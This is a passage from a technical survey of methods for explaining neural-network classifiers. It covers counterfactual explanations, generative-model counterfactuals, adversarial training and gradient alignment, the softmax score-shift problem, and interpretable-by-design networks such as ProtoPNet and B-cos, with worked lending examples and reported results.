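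For some data, a path can consist entirely of real examples. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Simpson, Millar and colleagues, 2025) explains how a network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. The path is a shortest chain of linked nodes from a distant baseline node to the node being explained. At each step, the method multiplies the gradient by the difference in features between the two nodes, then adds up these products along the chain. If there are several shortest chains, it combines their results. The method doesn't need an autoencoder, because the graph already shows which examples are neighbours.

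On four artificial graphs with known important nodes, this method identified those nodes better than Integrated Gradients with three standard baselines. Removing the nodes it ranked highly also lowered the network's output more, though the margins varied. On one graph the average drop was 0.042, compared with 0.019 for the best standard baseline, and on another it was 0.023, compared with 0.021. On the citation graph Cora, a standard baseline did slightly better. The method's completeness proof treats each path as continuous, but the calculation uses a single gradient for each jump between nodes, so the sum may be inaccurate when neighbours differ a lot. The removal test sets the chosen nodes' features to zero, which may produce unrealistic inputs.

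## The view that the best explanation is a realistic input with another outcome

Methods that follow the data manifold still produce a number for every feature. Some researchers show a counterfactual input instead. If a classifier labels a photographed face "not blond", the explanation is a realistic picture of the same face that the classifier labels "blond".

A refused loan applicant who asks why often wants this kind of answer. People can understand a counterfactual without learning to read a heat map, and anyone who can run the network can confirm that its output changes. A counterfactual also doesn't require dividing the score between features that act together. In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) give the example of a dataset in which every circle is twice as large as every square, and a classifier that has learned to tell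 them apart by size. A heat map can't show this because it can only highlight parts of the picture, and size is not a part. A counterfactual could show a larger square that the classifier calls a circle.

### The closest input that changes the output

Wachter and colleagues proposed the standard search in 2017. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, write it as

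$$\min_{x'}\; \big(f(x') - s\big)^2 + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

where $s$ is the target score, $d$ is a distance and $\lambda$ sets how much closeness matters. For a linear model with weights $w$, and with the squared length of the change as the distance, the solution is

$$x' = x + \frac{s - f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2 + \lambda}\; w$$

The change is a multiple of the input gradient, so it inherits the gradient's off-manifold part. In the previous section's lending example, where tax is always 0.4 times income, an applicant with an income of 100,000 and tax of 40,000 scores 1 under both models. If the lender requires 1.5, the closest approved inputs (for very small $\lambda$) are:

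| Model | Any input allowed | Only realistic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × income | income 150,000, tax 40,000 | income 150,000, tax 60,000 |
| 0.5 × income − tax | income 102,000, tax 36,000 | income 150,000, tax 60,000 |

Without a realism constraint, the second model's answer is to earn slightly more and pay less tax, which no applicant can do.

In an image network, the unrestricted search usually changes many pixels by amounts too small to see. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a network err. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare the search with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that reverses the sign of the score. For a linear model, DeepFool's change is $-f(x)\,w/\lVert w\rVert^2$, which is the limit of the solution above with $s = 0$ as $\lambda$ approaches zero. They claim that the two changes are equal at a particular non-zero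 $\lambda$, but this does not follow from their formula.

They also compared the methods on data tables on income, bail and credit. For neural networks on the income and bail data, the counterfactual search and the attacks made their largest changes to nearly the same features, with average rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97.

Realism alone does not separate explanations from attacks either. One counterfactual method and one attack both use a generative model to keep the altered input realistic. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the two methods solve the same problem if they share a generator and may change every feature. On the same data, the rank correlations between the two methods were 0.98 and 1.00.

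Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also call the two procedures formally equivalent and say they differ in what the changes mean. When an image of a 4 is changed so that the network classifies it as a 9, the new label matches human judgment if everyone now sees a 9, and is a mistake if everyone still sees a 4. An image that still looks like a 4 is a poor illustration of how a 4 differs from a 9, but it may reveal more about the network.

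### Searching among a generator's codes

Dombrowski and colleagues make realistic changes to an image using a normalising flow, a generative network that converts codes into images and can run exactly in reverse. They train the flow on images without changing the classifier. To explain a prediction, they run the flow in reverse to find the image's code $z$. They then compute how the probability of the target class changes with the code, move the code a small step in the direction that raises this probability, and convert the new code into an image. They repeat these steps until the classifier gives the target class a probability of at least 0.99.

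If $g$ is the generator, $J$ its matrix of derivatives and $\eta$ the step size, each step changes the picture by approximately

$$\Delta x = \eta\, J J^{\top}\, \nabla f(x)$$

For the lending data, a suitable generator is $g(z) = (z,\ 0.4z)$. Multiplying by $JJ^{\top}$ then turns both models' gradients into the same vector, (0.1, 0.04), and both searches end at the realistic applicant in the table.

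A flow for images has as many code numbers as pixel values, and its codes spread equally in all directions. Realistic images fill only a thin layer around the manifold, so a well-trained flow must compress the code directions that lead out of that layer. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a flow whose distribution is close enough to the data's, the off-manifold part of each step shrinks to zero as the layer gets thinner. Assuming that the generator can produce all the data, they prove a similar result for autoencoders and for generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose generators are trained to make a second network classify their outputs as real.

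In a test with data on a three-dimensional spiral, the median distance from the manifold after 1,000 successful searches was 2.34 when searching the input space and 0.01 when searching among codes. The team also turned handwritten 4s into 9s, gave blond hair to non-blond celebrities in photographs from the CelebA dataset, and changed healthy chest X-rays to show an enlarged heart. The 4s kept their slant and stroke width while the gap at the top closed.

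| Measure | Digits, pixel search | Digits, code search | Faces, pixel search | Faces, code search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from original in pixels | 2.54 | 4.82 | 2.84 | 19.10 |
| Distance from original in codes | 41.9 | 35.3 | 473.7 | 138.4 |
| IM1 (lower is better) | 1.60 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.81 |

IM1 measures how much better an autoencoder trained on the target class can rebuild the picture than one trained on the original class. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have criticised this metric. The adversarial face is far closer to the original in pixel distance, but the counterfactual is closer in code distance, so the generator also affects which input counts as closest.

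The researchers tested the pictures on separately trained, simpler classifiers rather than in a user study. These classifiers assigned the target class to counterfactuals much more often than to adversarial examples. This is good evidence that the pictures contain real signs of the target class, but it does not test whether they explain the original classifier. Suppose the original classifier recognises wolves by snow. A faithful counterfactual for a husky would add snow, but a classifier that ignores snow would still label the picture a husky. The faithful counterfactual would therefore score worse on this test than a convincing picture of a wolf.

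### Guiding a diffusion model

Recent work mostly uses diffusion models. The method adds enough noise to a photograph to hide its details but not its layout. The model then removes the noise in small steps, while the classifier's gradient pushes each step towards the target class and a penalty keeps the picture close to the original. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME was the first method to guide the denoising with classifier gradients in this way. ACE instead starts with an adversarial change and uses a diffusion model to make it more meaningful.

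An ordinary classifier has learned from clean photographs, so its gradients for noisy ones are unreliable. If $x_t$ is the noisy picture, $a_t$ the share of its variance that comes from the photograph and $\hat\varepsilon$ the model's estimate of the noise, one can estimate the clean picture in a single step:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - a_t}\;\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

FastDiME saves computation by giving this estimate to the classifier. *FiRe* warns that errors in the estimate can make the gradients unstable, and that the method still has limited control over where the picture changes. *MaskDiME* (2026) restricts the changes to regions selected using the classifier's gradients. This should reduce irrelevant edits, but it may miss a region where saturation flattens the gradient.

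Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, avoid the separate noise-tolerant classifier by building the classifier into the diffusion model through a layer of named concepts that users can switch on and off. On benchmarks that include CelebA, they report flip rates (the share of attempts that change the prediction) at least as high as those of earlier methods, with less distorted pictures that stay closer to the originals. The flip rate alone is not very informative, because adversarial examples change predictions too. Realism scores that compare a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones mostly measure the quality of the generator.

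### Filling in what a mask removes

Generators can also improve removal methods. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, replace the removed pixels with plausible content. Their method, FIDO, gives each pixel a probability of staying visible and draws random masks $m$ from these probabilities, with 1 for a visible pixel and 0 for a removed one. A generator fills the gaps to match the visible pixels, and the classifier scores the completed picture $\phi(x, m)$. FIDO then adjusts the probabilities to minimise

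$$\mathbb{E}\big[-s(\phi(x, m)) + \lambda \times \text{number of visible pixels}\big]$$

where $s$ is the log-odds of the original class. The result is a small region that keeps the prediction intact when the generator invents the rest. Chang and colleagues also tried the reverse, looking for the smallest region whose replacement destroys the prediction, but this gave more scattered maps. They suspect that the task is too easy, since raising any of the 999 other ImageNet classes is enough, and adversarial examples exploit the same freedom.

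Chang and colleagues compared the maps on 50,000 ImageNet photographs by cropping each picture to the highlighted region and enlarging the crop. The score is lower, and better, when the crop is small and the classifier still recognises it. FIDO scored −0.021 with its best generator and 0.766 with blur, while Grad-CAM scored 0.433. However, boxes drawn around FIDO's regions missed the human-drawn box around the object in 57.0% of cases, compared with 46.9% for a box that always sits in the centre. The researchers reply, reasonably, that a classifier may need only part of an object. In another test, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with content from the same generator that FIDO had used. The shared generator doesn't explain FIDO's whole advantage, because versions with two weaker generators also beat blur and noise.

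Realistic infills create a new difficulty when features carry the same information. Suppose a network uses only the first of the two thermometers that always agree. If the first reading is missing, a good generator restores it from the second and the score stays the same, so the explanation gives no weight to the only feature the network uses.

### What users learned from an invertible classifier

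*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes user tests of counterfactual methods as scarce. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) ran an unusually careful test in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*. They generated pictures of two abstract animals built from blocks, which differ in leg position. When the legs were ambiguous, the animal's colour gave extra information about the class. Block shape correlated with leg position but added no information in those cases, and background and posture were unrelated to the class.

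The classifier was itself an invertible network. It converts a picture into features $z = \varphi(x)$ and computes the score $w \cdot z + b$. Moving the features along $w$ and running the network backwards gives the counterfactual

$$x' = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

whose score is higher by exactly $\alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$. Participants saw either rows of such counterfactuals or a simple grid of pictures sorted by the classifier's score, and then judged whether each attribute was relevant to the classifier. A third group saw another type of explanation, based on automatically discovered concepts, and answered only about 32% of the questions correctly. Of the 240 participants, 192 gave valid responses, including 62 who saw counterfactuals and 71 who saw the grid.

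| Attribute | Correct answer | Grid: % correct | Counterfactuals: % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | relevant | 85.9 | 100.0 |
| Colour | relevant | 59.2 | 82.3 |
| Block shape | relevant | 93.0 | 90.3 |
| Background | irrelevant | 95.8 | 79.0 |
| Posture | irrelevant | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| All | | 80.8 | 84.5 |

The overall difference was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour cue, which was hard to see in the grid, but their slight background changes misled some participants. The differences for legs, colour and background were significant, although Sixt and colleagues had not planned those comparisons.

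The background "errors" are less clearly errors for single predictions. Changing only the background flipped 2.6% of the classifier's predictions, compared with 3.9% for block shape. Sixt and colleagues treated background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction across pictures, but it could still change the prediction for a particular picture.

### Many counterfactuals for one input

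An input usually has many counterfactuals. In the first lending example, an applicant with an income of 60,000 and one missed payment scored 2. If approval requires a score of 3, either an income of 80,000 or no missed payments would be enough, so an explanation that shows only one of these changes leaves out the other.

A search can instead look for several counterfactuals at once and reward differences between them. This gives a fuller explanation, but someone must still decide how many to show and in what order. Ranking them by closeness is questionable, because closeness depends on how one weighs income against missed payments. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) argues that measures of closeness can overlook how much effort a change requires from the user. After a two-day study in which 41 people faced realistic credit applications, the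 paper recommends measures of effort that adapt to each person.

### Separating the generator from the classifier

A harder problem is that every realistic counterfactual depends on a generator as well as the classifier. In the circles and squares example, if every circle in the data is large and every square is small, a large square is off-manifold. A generator trained only on these data would turn a small square into a large circle, changing shape and size together. The resulting image would look the same whether the classifier relied on size or shape. A large square would have revealed the shortcut, but the realism requirement rules it out. The lending example has the same problem, because the two models share a counterfactual but use tax differently.

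Partial correlations cause milder versions of this. In the experiment by Sixt and colleagues, block shape changed more than colour along the counterfactuals (0.62 against 0.44 on a common scale), although colour had the larger effect on the classifier's score when each changed alone. The size of a visible change therefore does not reliably measure importance. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) proves that, for edits meant to show cause and effect, generators that produce the same distribution of images can give qualitatively different counterfactuals.

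A generator may also be unable to draw the cue that a classifier uses, such as a faint watermark. The proof for autoencoders and GANs then no longer applies, because it assumes that the generator covers all the data. Generators can add irrelevant detail too. One of the GANs that Dombrowski and colleagues used altered the backgrounds in its counterfactuals, and it failed to reproduce an arm in a photograph. The researchers also generated convincing faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels but shrank them to 64 by 64 before passing them to the classifier, so most of the fine detail that the generator added never reached it.

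One response is to use a generator trained on far more than the classifier's training data. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* uses large general-purpose diffusion models, whose training data probably included large squares, though the method is still limited to subjects that those models cover. Some diffusion methods also use a second, more robust classifier to make the changes meaningful. Because a change might then reflect it rather than the classifier under study, the paper aims to reduce the second classifier's influence.

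Other methods tie the generator more closely to the classifier. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) object that methods with an outside generator neglect the classifier's own features and decision boundaries. Their method reflects a picture's internal features across the boundary between two classes and converts the result back into a picture. They report that, on four image datasets, it was better than earlier methods at changing the prediction while keeping the picture similar. But a learned network does the conversion, and it can also omit details or add false ones. The invertible classifier of Sixt and colleagues avoids this problem because its inverse is exact, but this approach can only explain networks built to be invertible.

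Researchers can train one ordinary classifier on data with a planted cue and another on data without it, then explain both with the same generator and settings. If the counterfactuals differ systematically, the difference comes from the classifiers. If they look the same, either the first classifier ignored the cue or the generator could not show it. Adding the cue to pictures by hand and running the classifier again can distinguish these cases, but only for a cue that someone already suspects.

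## The view that the network has to change, not the explanation method

All the methods so far take the trained network as it is, but some researchers think the network itself is the problem. Ordinary training may leave most of the gradient off-manifold, so some would train the network differently to make its plain gradient readable. Others would build networks whose own computation serves as the explanation. In 2019 Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead.

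### Training against small changes

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify the worst nearby version of each training image. If $\ell$ is the loss (the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer) and $\varepsilon$ is the budget for changes, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

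An inner search alters each image in several small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss, while keeping the total change within a set limit. The training step then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered image correctly.

Bordt and colleagues measured the effect of adversarial training on MNIST32, the digits whose 10-dimensional manifold they know exactly. It raised the gradient's average tangent fraction from 0.31 to 0.68, well above the 0.40 that Input × Gradient reached on the standard network. The fraction also rose on the other datasets they tested. In ordinary training the fraction declines as the network fits the labels, but with adversarial training it did not.

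The lending example suggests why. The two models, 0.1 × income and 0.5 × income − tax, give every real applicant the same score. But altering an application by a distance of 0.1 can change the first model's score by up to 0.01 and the second's by up to 0.11. Of all the linear models that give real applicants these scores, the least sensitive has weights (0.086, 0.034), the same as the projected gradient from the section on the data manifold. Training for robustness therefore favours the weights that projection would give, without requiring an estimate of the manifold. The units still matter, because they determine which changes count as small.

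### BlockMNIST and leaking features

A higher tangent fraction does not show that a gradient highlights what the network uses. To test whether gradients do this, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the part of each image that determines the class is known. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a pattern of lines unrelated to the class. The digit is equally likely to be in either position.

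Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the line pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, so both kinds of network relied on the digit. The standard networks' gradients nevertheless highlighted the line pattern as well as the digit, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image, the standard gradients highlighted only the digit too. In the original task, the gradient for one image also marks places where other images have their informative features, an effect they call feature leakage. They prove that it can occur in a simplified version of the task. In their example, each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are 0. A network with one very wide hidden layer can separate the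 classes with the widest possible margin and have equally large gradients at all of the first five positions and zero gradients at the last five.

A classifier that adds the first five numbers behaves this way. Adversarial training rules it out if every number can be changed by 0.35, because subtracting 0.35 from all five turns a sum of 1 into −0.75. A robust classifier could count only the part of each number above 0.5 or below −0.5. Its gradient is zero wherever the input is zero, so the gradient marks only the number that determines the class. The adversarially trained networks in the experiment showed the same pattern.

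The leaked gradient is still accurate, because raising any of the first five numbers in the adding classifier does raise the score. The map is misleading only when read as a record of what the network relied on in this input. Input × Gradient fixes the problem in the ten-number case without retraining, since it gives zeros no credit. But it could still give credit to the line pattern in BlockMNIST, whose pixels are not all zero.

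For ordinary photographs, nobody knows in advance which pixels are informative. Shah and colleagues therefore adapt the remove-and-retrain benchmark. They train one new network on only the $k$ per cent of each image's pixels with the largest gradients and another on the $k$ per cent with the smallest, and compare the two accuracies:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

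A random ranking scores zero on average. Small standard networks scored above zero on SVHN house numbers but mostly no better than random on FashionMNIST. Standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet scored below zero whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative. Adversarially trained networks scored above zero on all four datasets, and larger budgets raised their scores. On SVHN with $k$ at 10%, they scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the standard networks.

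Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR's main limitation is its assumption that the new networks learn the same features as the network under study. BlockMNIST does not depend on this assumption, so it is better evidence that robust training changes what the gradient highlights.

### Robustness away from the manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, try to explain why robust networks have readable gradients. They add random noise $u$ to an image and compare the effect of its off-manifold part, $u_{\text{off}}$, with the effect of the whole:

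$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}$$

A small $\rho$ means that the network is robust off the manifold relative to its overall sensitivity. For very small noise, the change in output is the gradient times the noise. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the average squared change is $\sigma^2$ times the squared length of the gradient. For the off-manifold noise, only the off-manifold part of the gradient counts, so

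$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \nabla f - \mathrm{proj}\,\nabla f\rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f\rVert^2} = 1 - (\text{tangent fraction})^2$$

As the tangent fraction rises from 0.31 to 0.68, $\rho$ falls from 0.90 to 0.54. This is the equivalence that Srinivas and colleagues prove between off-manifold robustness and a tangent gradient. Because the two are the same property measured in different ways, the theorem cannot explain why training produces either of them.

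For that, they offer an informal argument about a related method, gradient-norm regularisation, which adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$ to the loss. By Pythagoras, the penalty splits into a tangent part and an off-manifold part. A network must have some slope along the manifold to tell realistic images apart, so shrinking the tangent part makes the labels harder to fit. Training can reduce the off-manifold part first, because doing so doesn't make the labels harder to fit. If the argument is right, accuracy will suffer only once the penalty is strong enough to flatten the tangent part as well.

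They tested this by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient-norm regularisation, random noise or adversarial training, each at many strengths. They took the tangent spaces from an autoencoder with a 128-dimensional code. They then changed the images by a fixed amount along or away from the manifold and measured how much the output changed.

They also needed a measure of how readable a gradient is. They chose its similarity to the density gradient, the direction in which an image becomes more typical of the data. A diffusion model supplies this direction: it is proportional to the difference between the model's denoised version of a picture and the picture itself. To compare the two gradients, they used an image-similarity measure that matches human judgments well. All three kinds of training produced the same sequence:

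| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | Sensitivity along the manifold | Gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | high | lower than off-manifold | noisy | high |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | low | roughly unchanged | most similar to the density gradient | still good |
| Excessive robustness | low | falling | less similar again | drops sharply |

On full-size ImageNet photographs, the similarity also rose with the strength of adversarial training. The researchers trained excessively robust networks only on a 64-by-64-pixel version, where both similarity and accuracy eventually fell. These results fit the prediction well. However, similarity to the density gradient shows that a gradient resembles image structure, not that it explains the network's prediction well.

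### Signal and distractor

The tangent space includes every realistic change to an image, even a change to the background that has nothing to do with the class. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which does not. In a picture of a bird, the signal might be the bird and the distractor the sky. Formally, the signal is the smallest set of pixels that leaves a remainder statistically independent of the class, and the distractor is that remainder.

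They claim that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probability of every class, lie within the signal. By Bayes' rule, if all classes are equally common,

$$\nabla \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(x \mid j)$$

If the distractor's contribution to $\nabla \log p(x \mid j)$ is the same for every class, it cancels, because the probabilities $p(j \mid x)$ sum to 1.

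But independence from the class does not guarantee an equal contribution. Suppose an image has two squares, each black or white at random, and the class is "same" or "different". Either square alone is independent of the class, so the definition makes one the signal and the other the distractor. An ideal classifier must use both, and its gradient is non-zero for both. The claim holds if the signal and distractor are also independent of each other within each class, as they would be if any bird could appear against any sky.

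An experiment with that kind of independence supports it. Srinivas and colleagues placed the letter A above or below each MNIST digit as a distractor, then added noise to either the letter or the digit. A standard network was more robust to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. They also note that some datasets, such as plain MNIST, have no distractor. The whole digit is signal there, so even an ideal classifier's gradient has nothing to leave out.

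### Shifting every score

There is a more basic problem with reading the gradient of a single class's score, even in a robust network. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that any function $g(x)$ can be added to all the scores without affecting the probabilities:

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

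However, the gradient of each score changes by $\nabla g(x)$, which can be any vector. Suppose a lender's network scores "approve" as 0.1 × income and "refuse" as a constant 1. Adding 5 × tax to both scores leaves every probability unchanged, but tax now dominates the gradient of the "approve" score.

Anders and colleagues proved that two networks can agree on all realistic inputs and still differ in the gradient components that point off the data manifold. The score shift is more damaging because the networks give the same probabilities for every possible input. The tangent part of the gradient can also change, so projection does not help.

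*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, a standard ImageNet network. After a change to the network that left its probabilities intact, Grad-CAM maps computed from the pre-softmax scores kept highlighting the upper left corner of the picture, while maps computed from the probabilities did not change.

Explaining the log-probability of a class, or the difference between two classes' scores, avoids the shift because $g$ cancels in both. This changes the question to why the network preferred one class to others, which is often what people want to know. Gradients can still be unreliable, however. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapid ripple, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the loss. This changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$, but it can change the slope in each direction by as much as $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$,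 the slope can change by up to 10.

### The density implied by the scores

The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine $g$. Why, then, do score gradients show any structure? Srinivas and Fleuret propose treating $e^{f_i(x)}$ as an unscaled probability density for images of class $i$. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule then gives exactly the softmax probabilities, and the gradient of the score becomes a density gradient:

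$$\nabla f_i(x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid i)$$

On this reading, the gradient points towards images that are more typical of the class, according to a density that nobody trained the network to learn. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that gradients look structured when this implicit density resembles the real one.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with four versions of the same ResNet-18. One was trained with an extra term called score matching, which pushes the implicit density towards that of the data ("score" in this name means the density gradient). Another had a term that pushes the implicit density away from that of the data, and a third had gradient-norm regularisation. To judge the densities, they started from random inputs, followed the gradient to images with high scores, and recorded how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

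| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Generated images recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| With score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| With reversed score matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| With gradient-norm regularisation | 76.60 | 80.07 |

The gradient maps were clearest for score matching and gradient-norm regularisation and noisiest for the reversed version, as the hypothesis predicts. Gradient-norm regularisation lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, against 5.8 for score matching, although the researchers report that other settings of score matching lowered it less. The hypothesis is less convincing for ordinary networks. The standard network's implicit density was higher for images with added noise than for real ones, so that density was a poor model of the data.

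In another test, Srinivas and Fleuret used each network's gradients to select the least relevant pixels in an image, replaced those pixels with the image's mean value, and measured the standard network's accuracy. The standard network stayed more accurate when the pixels were selected with gradients from the score-matched or gradient-norm networks than with its own. This could mean that the standard network relies on the pixels those gradients mark as relevant, and that its own gradient is too noisy to show them. It could also mean that the other networks' gradients are good at locating objects, and that covering the background does little harm to any competent classifier. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using score gradients to interpret classifiers, but if people must use them, they recommend networks trained in one of these two ways.

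### The network that made the decision

The obvious objection to retraining is that it explains a different network. If a lender replaces the network that refused an applicant with a robust one, the new network's gradient explains the new network's decisions. The two networks may rely on different features even when they agree on the applicant. Suppose a standard image classifier relies on a faint watermark. A robust network cannot rely on the watermark if the adversarial budget is large enough to erase it. The robust network's saliency map would then rightly omit the watermark, and someone who took the map as an explanation of the original network would miss the flaw.

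This objection does not apply if the lender uses the robust network from the start. The lender then has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a readable gradient. The CIFAR-100 results suggest that the loss of accuracy can be small, but that it rises steeply once robustness becomes excessive. Robustness also improves only the gradient. A robust network's score can still be flat around an input, and a user still has to decide which question to answer with the map.

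### A network that compares parts

An interpretable-by-design network goes further by making the explanation a step in the computation. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known example for images, a prototypical part network (ProtoPNet) trained to recognise 200 species of bird. It compares parts of a new picture with prototypes, which are parts of training pictures, and classifies the picture by how well they match.

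An ordinary convolutional network first turns the picture into a 7-by-7 grid, with a vector of 128 to 512 numbers in each cell. Each prototype is a vector of the same length, and each species has ten of them. The network computes the squared distance $D$ between a prototype and every cell and turns it into a similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \log\frac{D+1}{D+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The similarity is high when the distance is close to zero. The network keeps only the highest value across the grid, so it doesn't matter where in the picture the part appears. A species' score is a weighted sum of these similarities. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the explanation includes a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 to one of its wing.

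Training first fits the grid vectors and prototypes together, with extra loss terms that draw each picture towards a prototype of its own species and away from those of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest grid vector from a training picture of the same species, so that a real picture can illustrate it. Finally, it adjusts the weights of the last layer, keeping most weights between a species and other species' prototypes near zero.

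Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks on cropped bird photographs:

| Underlying network | Ordinary version (%) | ProtoPNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6 | 76.1 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 |

ProtoPNet raised the accuracy of the two weakest networks and lowered that of the others by between 0.3 and 3.5 percentage points. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but combining ordinary networks usually raises accuracy too, so this does not show that a network can be made interpretable without losing accuracy.

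A review of such models, *This looks like what?* (2025), gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its last layer is linear, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two, but researchers have to check whether the prototypes are meaningful. Chen and colleagues found that some prototypes matched patches from several species, usually pieces of background, and they remove such prototypes automatically.

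The pictures that illustrate the prototypes also need checking. ProtoPNet finds them by enlarging the 7-by-7 similarity map to the size of the photograph, as Grad-CAM does with its own map, although each cell may depend on a much wider area than it covers. A high similarity between two heads also does not show whether the network matched their colour, their shape or something a person would not notice. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes a method for explaining the prototypes after training, although ProtoPNet was designed to avoid post-hoc explanation.

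### A network that is linear for each input

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, keep the usual layers of an image network but change what each unit computes. An ordinary linear unit multiplies its input $x$ by its weights $w$. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1, giving $\hat w$, and also multiplies the result by a power of the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $\hat w$:

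$$\text{B-cos}(x) = |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}\;\hat w^{\top}x$$

With $B = 1$ this is a linear unit. With $B = 2$, an input at 60 degrees to the weights produces half the linear output, because the cosine is 0.5. The output cannot exceed the length of the input, and reaches that limit only if the weights point in the same direction as the input. Training rewards high scores for the correct class, so it pushes the weights to align with patterns typical of that class.

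For any given input, the cosine factors are just numbers, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Multiplying these matrices together gives a single one for the whole network:

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x, \qquad A_i = W_{ci}(x)\,x_i$$

where $A_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to the score of class $c$. The network has no constant terms, so the contributions sum exactly to the score. A ReLU network without constants also reduces to a matrix for each input, and its contributions are then Input × Gradient. As *B-cos GNNs* (2026) notes in extending the method to networks for graphs, the weights of a ReLU network do not generally align with the input in this way.

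A baseline of zero would normally give no credit to black pixels. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by storing each colour value with its complement, so black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). In its CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy was 93.5% with $B = 1$, 93.2% with $B = 2$ and 92.4% with $B = 2.5$, while higher values of $B$ made the explanations better at locating the relevant object. A version with $B = 2$ and no other non-linear step reached 91.5%. On ImageNet, the paper reports accuracy similar to conventional networks, and above 80% for its strongest models. *COMIX* (2025), which uses B-cos networks for prototype-based explanations, also describes their ImageNet performance as competitive.

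Böhle and colleagues call the matrix a faithful summary of the whole computation. It reproduces the score exactly but doesn't show how its own entries depend on the input. For example, when a single unit with $B = 2$ and weights (1, 0) receives the input (1, 1), the cosine is 0.71, so the output is 0.71 and the contributions are 0.71 and 0. The second feature's contribution is 0, yet setting the feature to 0 raises the output to 1 and setting it to 2 lowers the output to 0.45, because the feature changes the angle between the input and the weights. Input × Gradient gives contributions of 1.06 and −0.35, which also sum to 0.71 but show the second feature's negative effect. The same issue arises in vision transformers, where the method treats the attention weights as fixed although they depend on the input. Transformers also add position information that the pixel contributions don't cover,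 so those contributions no longer sum exactly to the score.

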